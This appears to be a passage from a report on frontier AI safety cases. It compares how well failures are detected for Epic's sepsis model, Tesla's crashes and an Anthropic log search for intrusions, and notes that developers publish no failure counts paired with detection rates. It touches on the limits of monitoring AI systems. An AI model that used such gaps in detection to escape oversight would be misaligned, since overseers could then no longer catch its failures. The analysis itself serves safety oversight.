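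*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that some doubts about a safety case will remain, and discusses which ones developers should resolve first. If no one has measured how likely a hazard is to be detected, that is a strong candidate to resolve early.

Regulators have so far asked for something less specific. Some rules require developers to explain in a report on each model why they are releasing it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The paper also notes that the effects of releasing such models are uncertain. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) reported that the leading AI companies had not yet published a safety case, and many of the examples that Feakins and colleagues discuss are sketches or templates.

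None of the three AI cases in the table fully meets these conditions. Epic's revised sepsis model comes closest, because independent researchers checked a known version against what happened to patients, though they could not count sepsis that nobody had suspected. Tesla's crash figures fall further short because nobody knows what share of crashes the company learns about. Anthropic's wider search used real logs of known models, but mainly from training and testing, and the share of intrusions it would catch is unknown. No developer of a general-purpose model appears to have published both a count of serious failures in ordinary customer use and an estimate of the share it detects.
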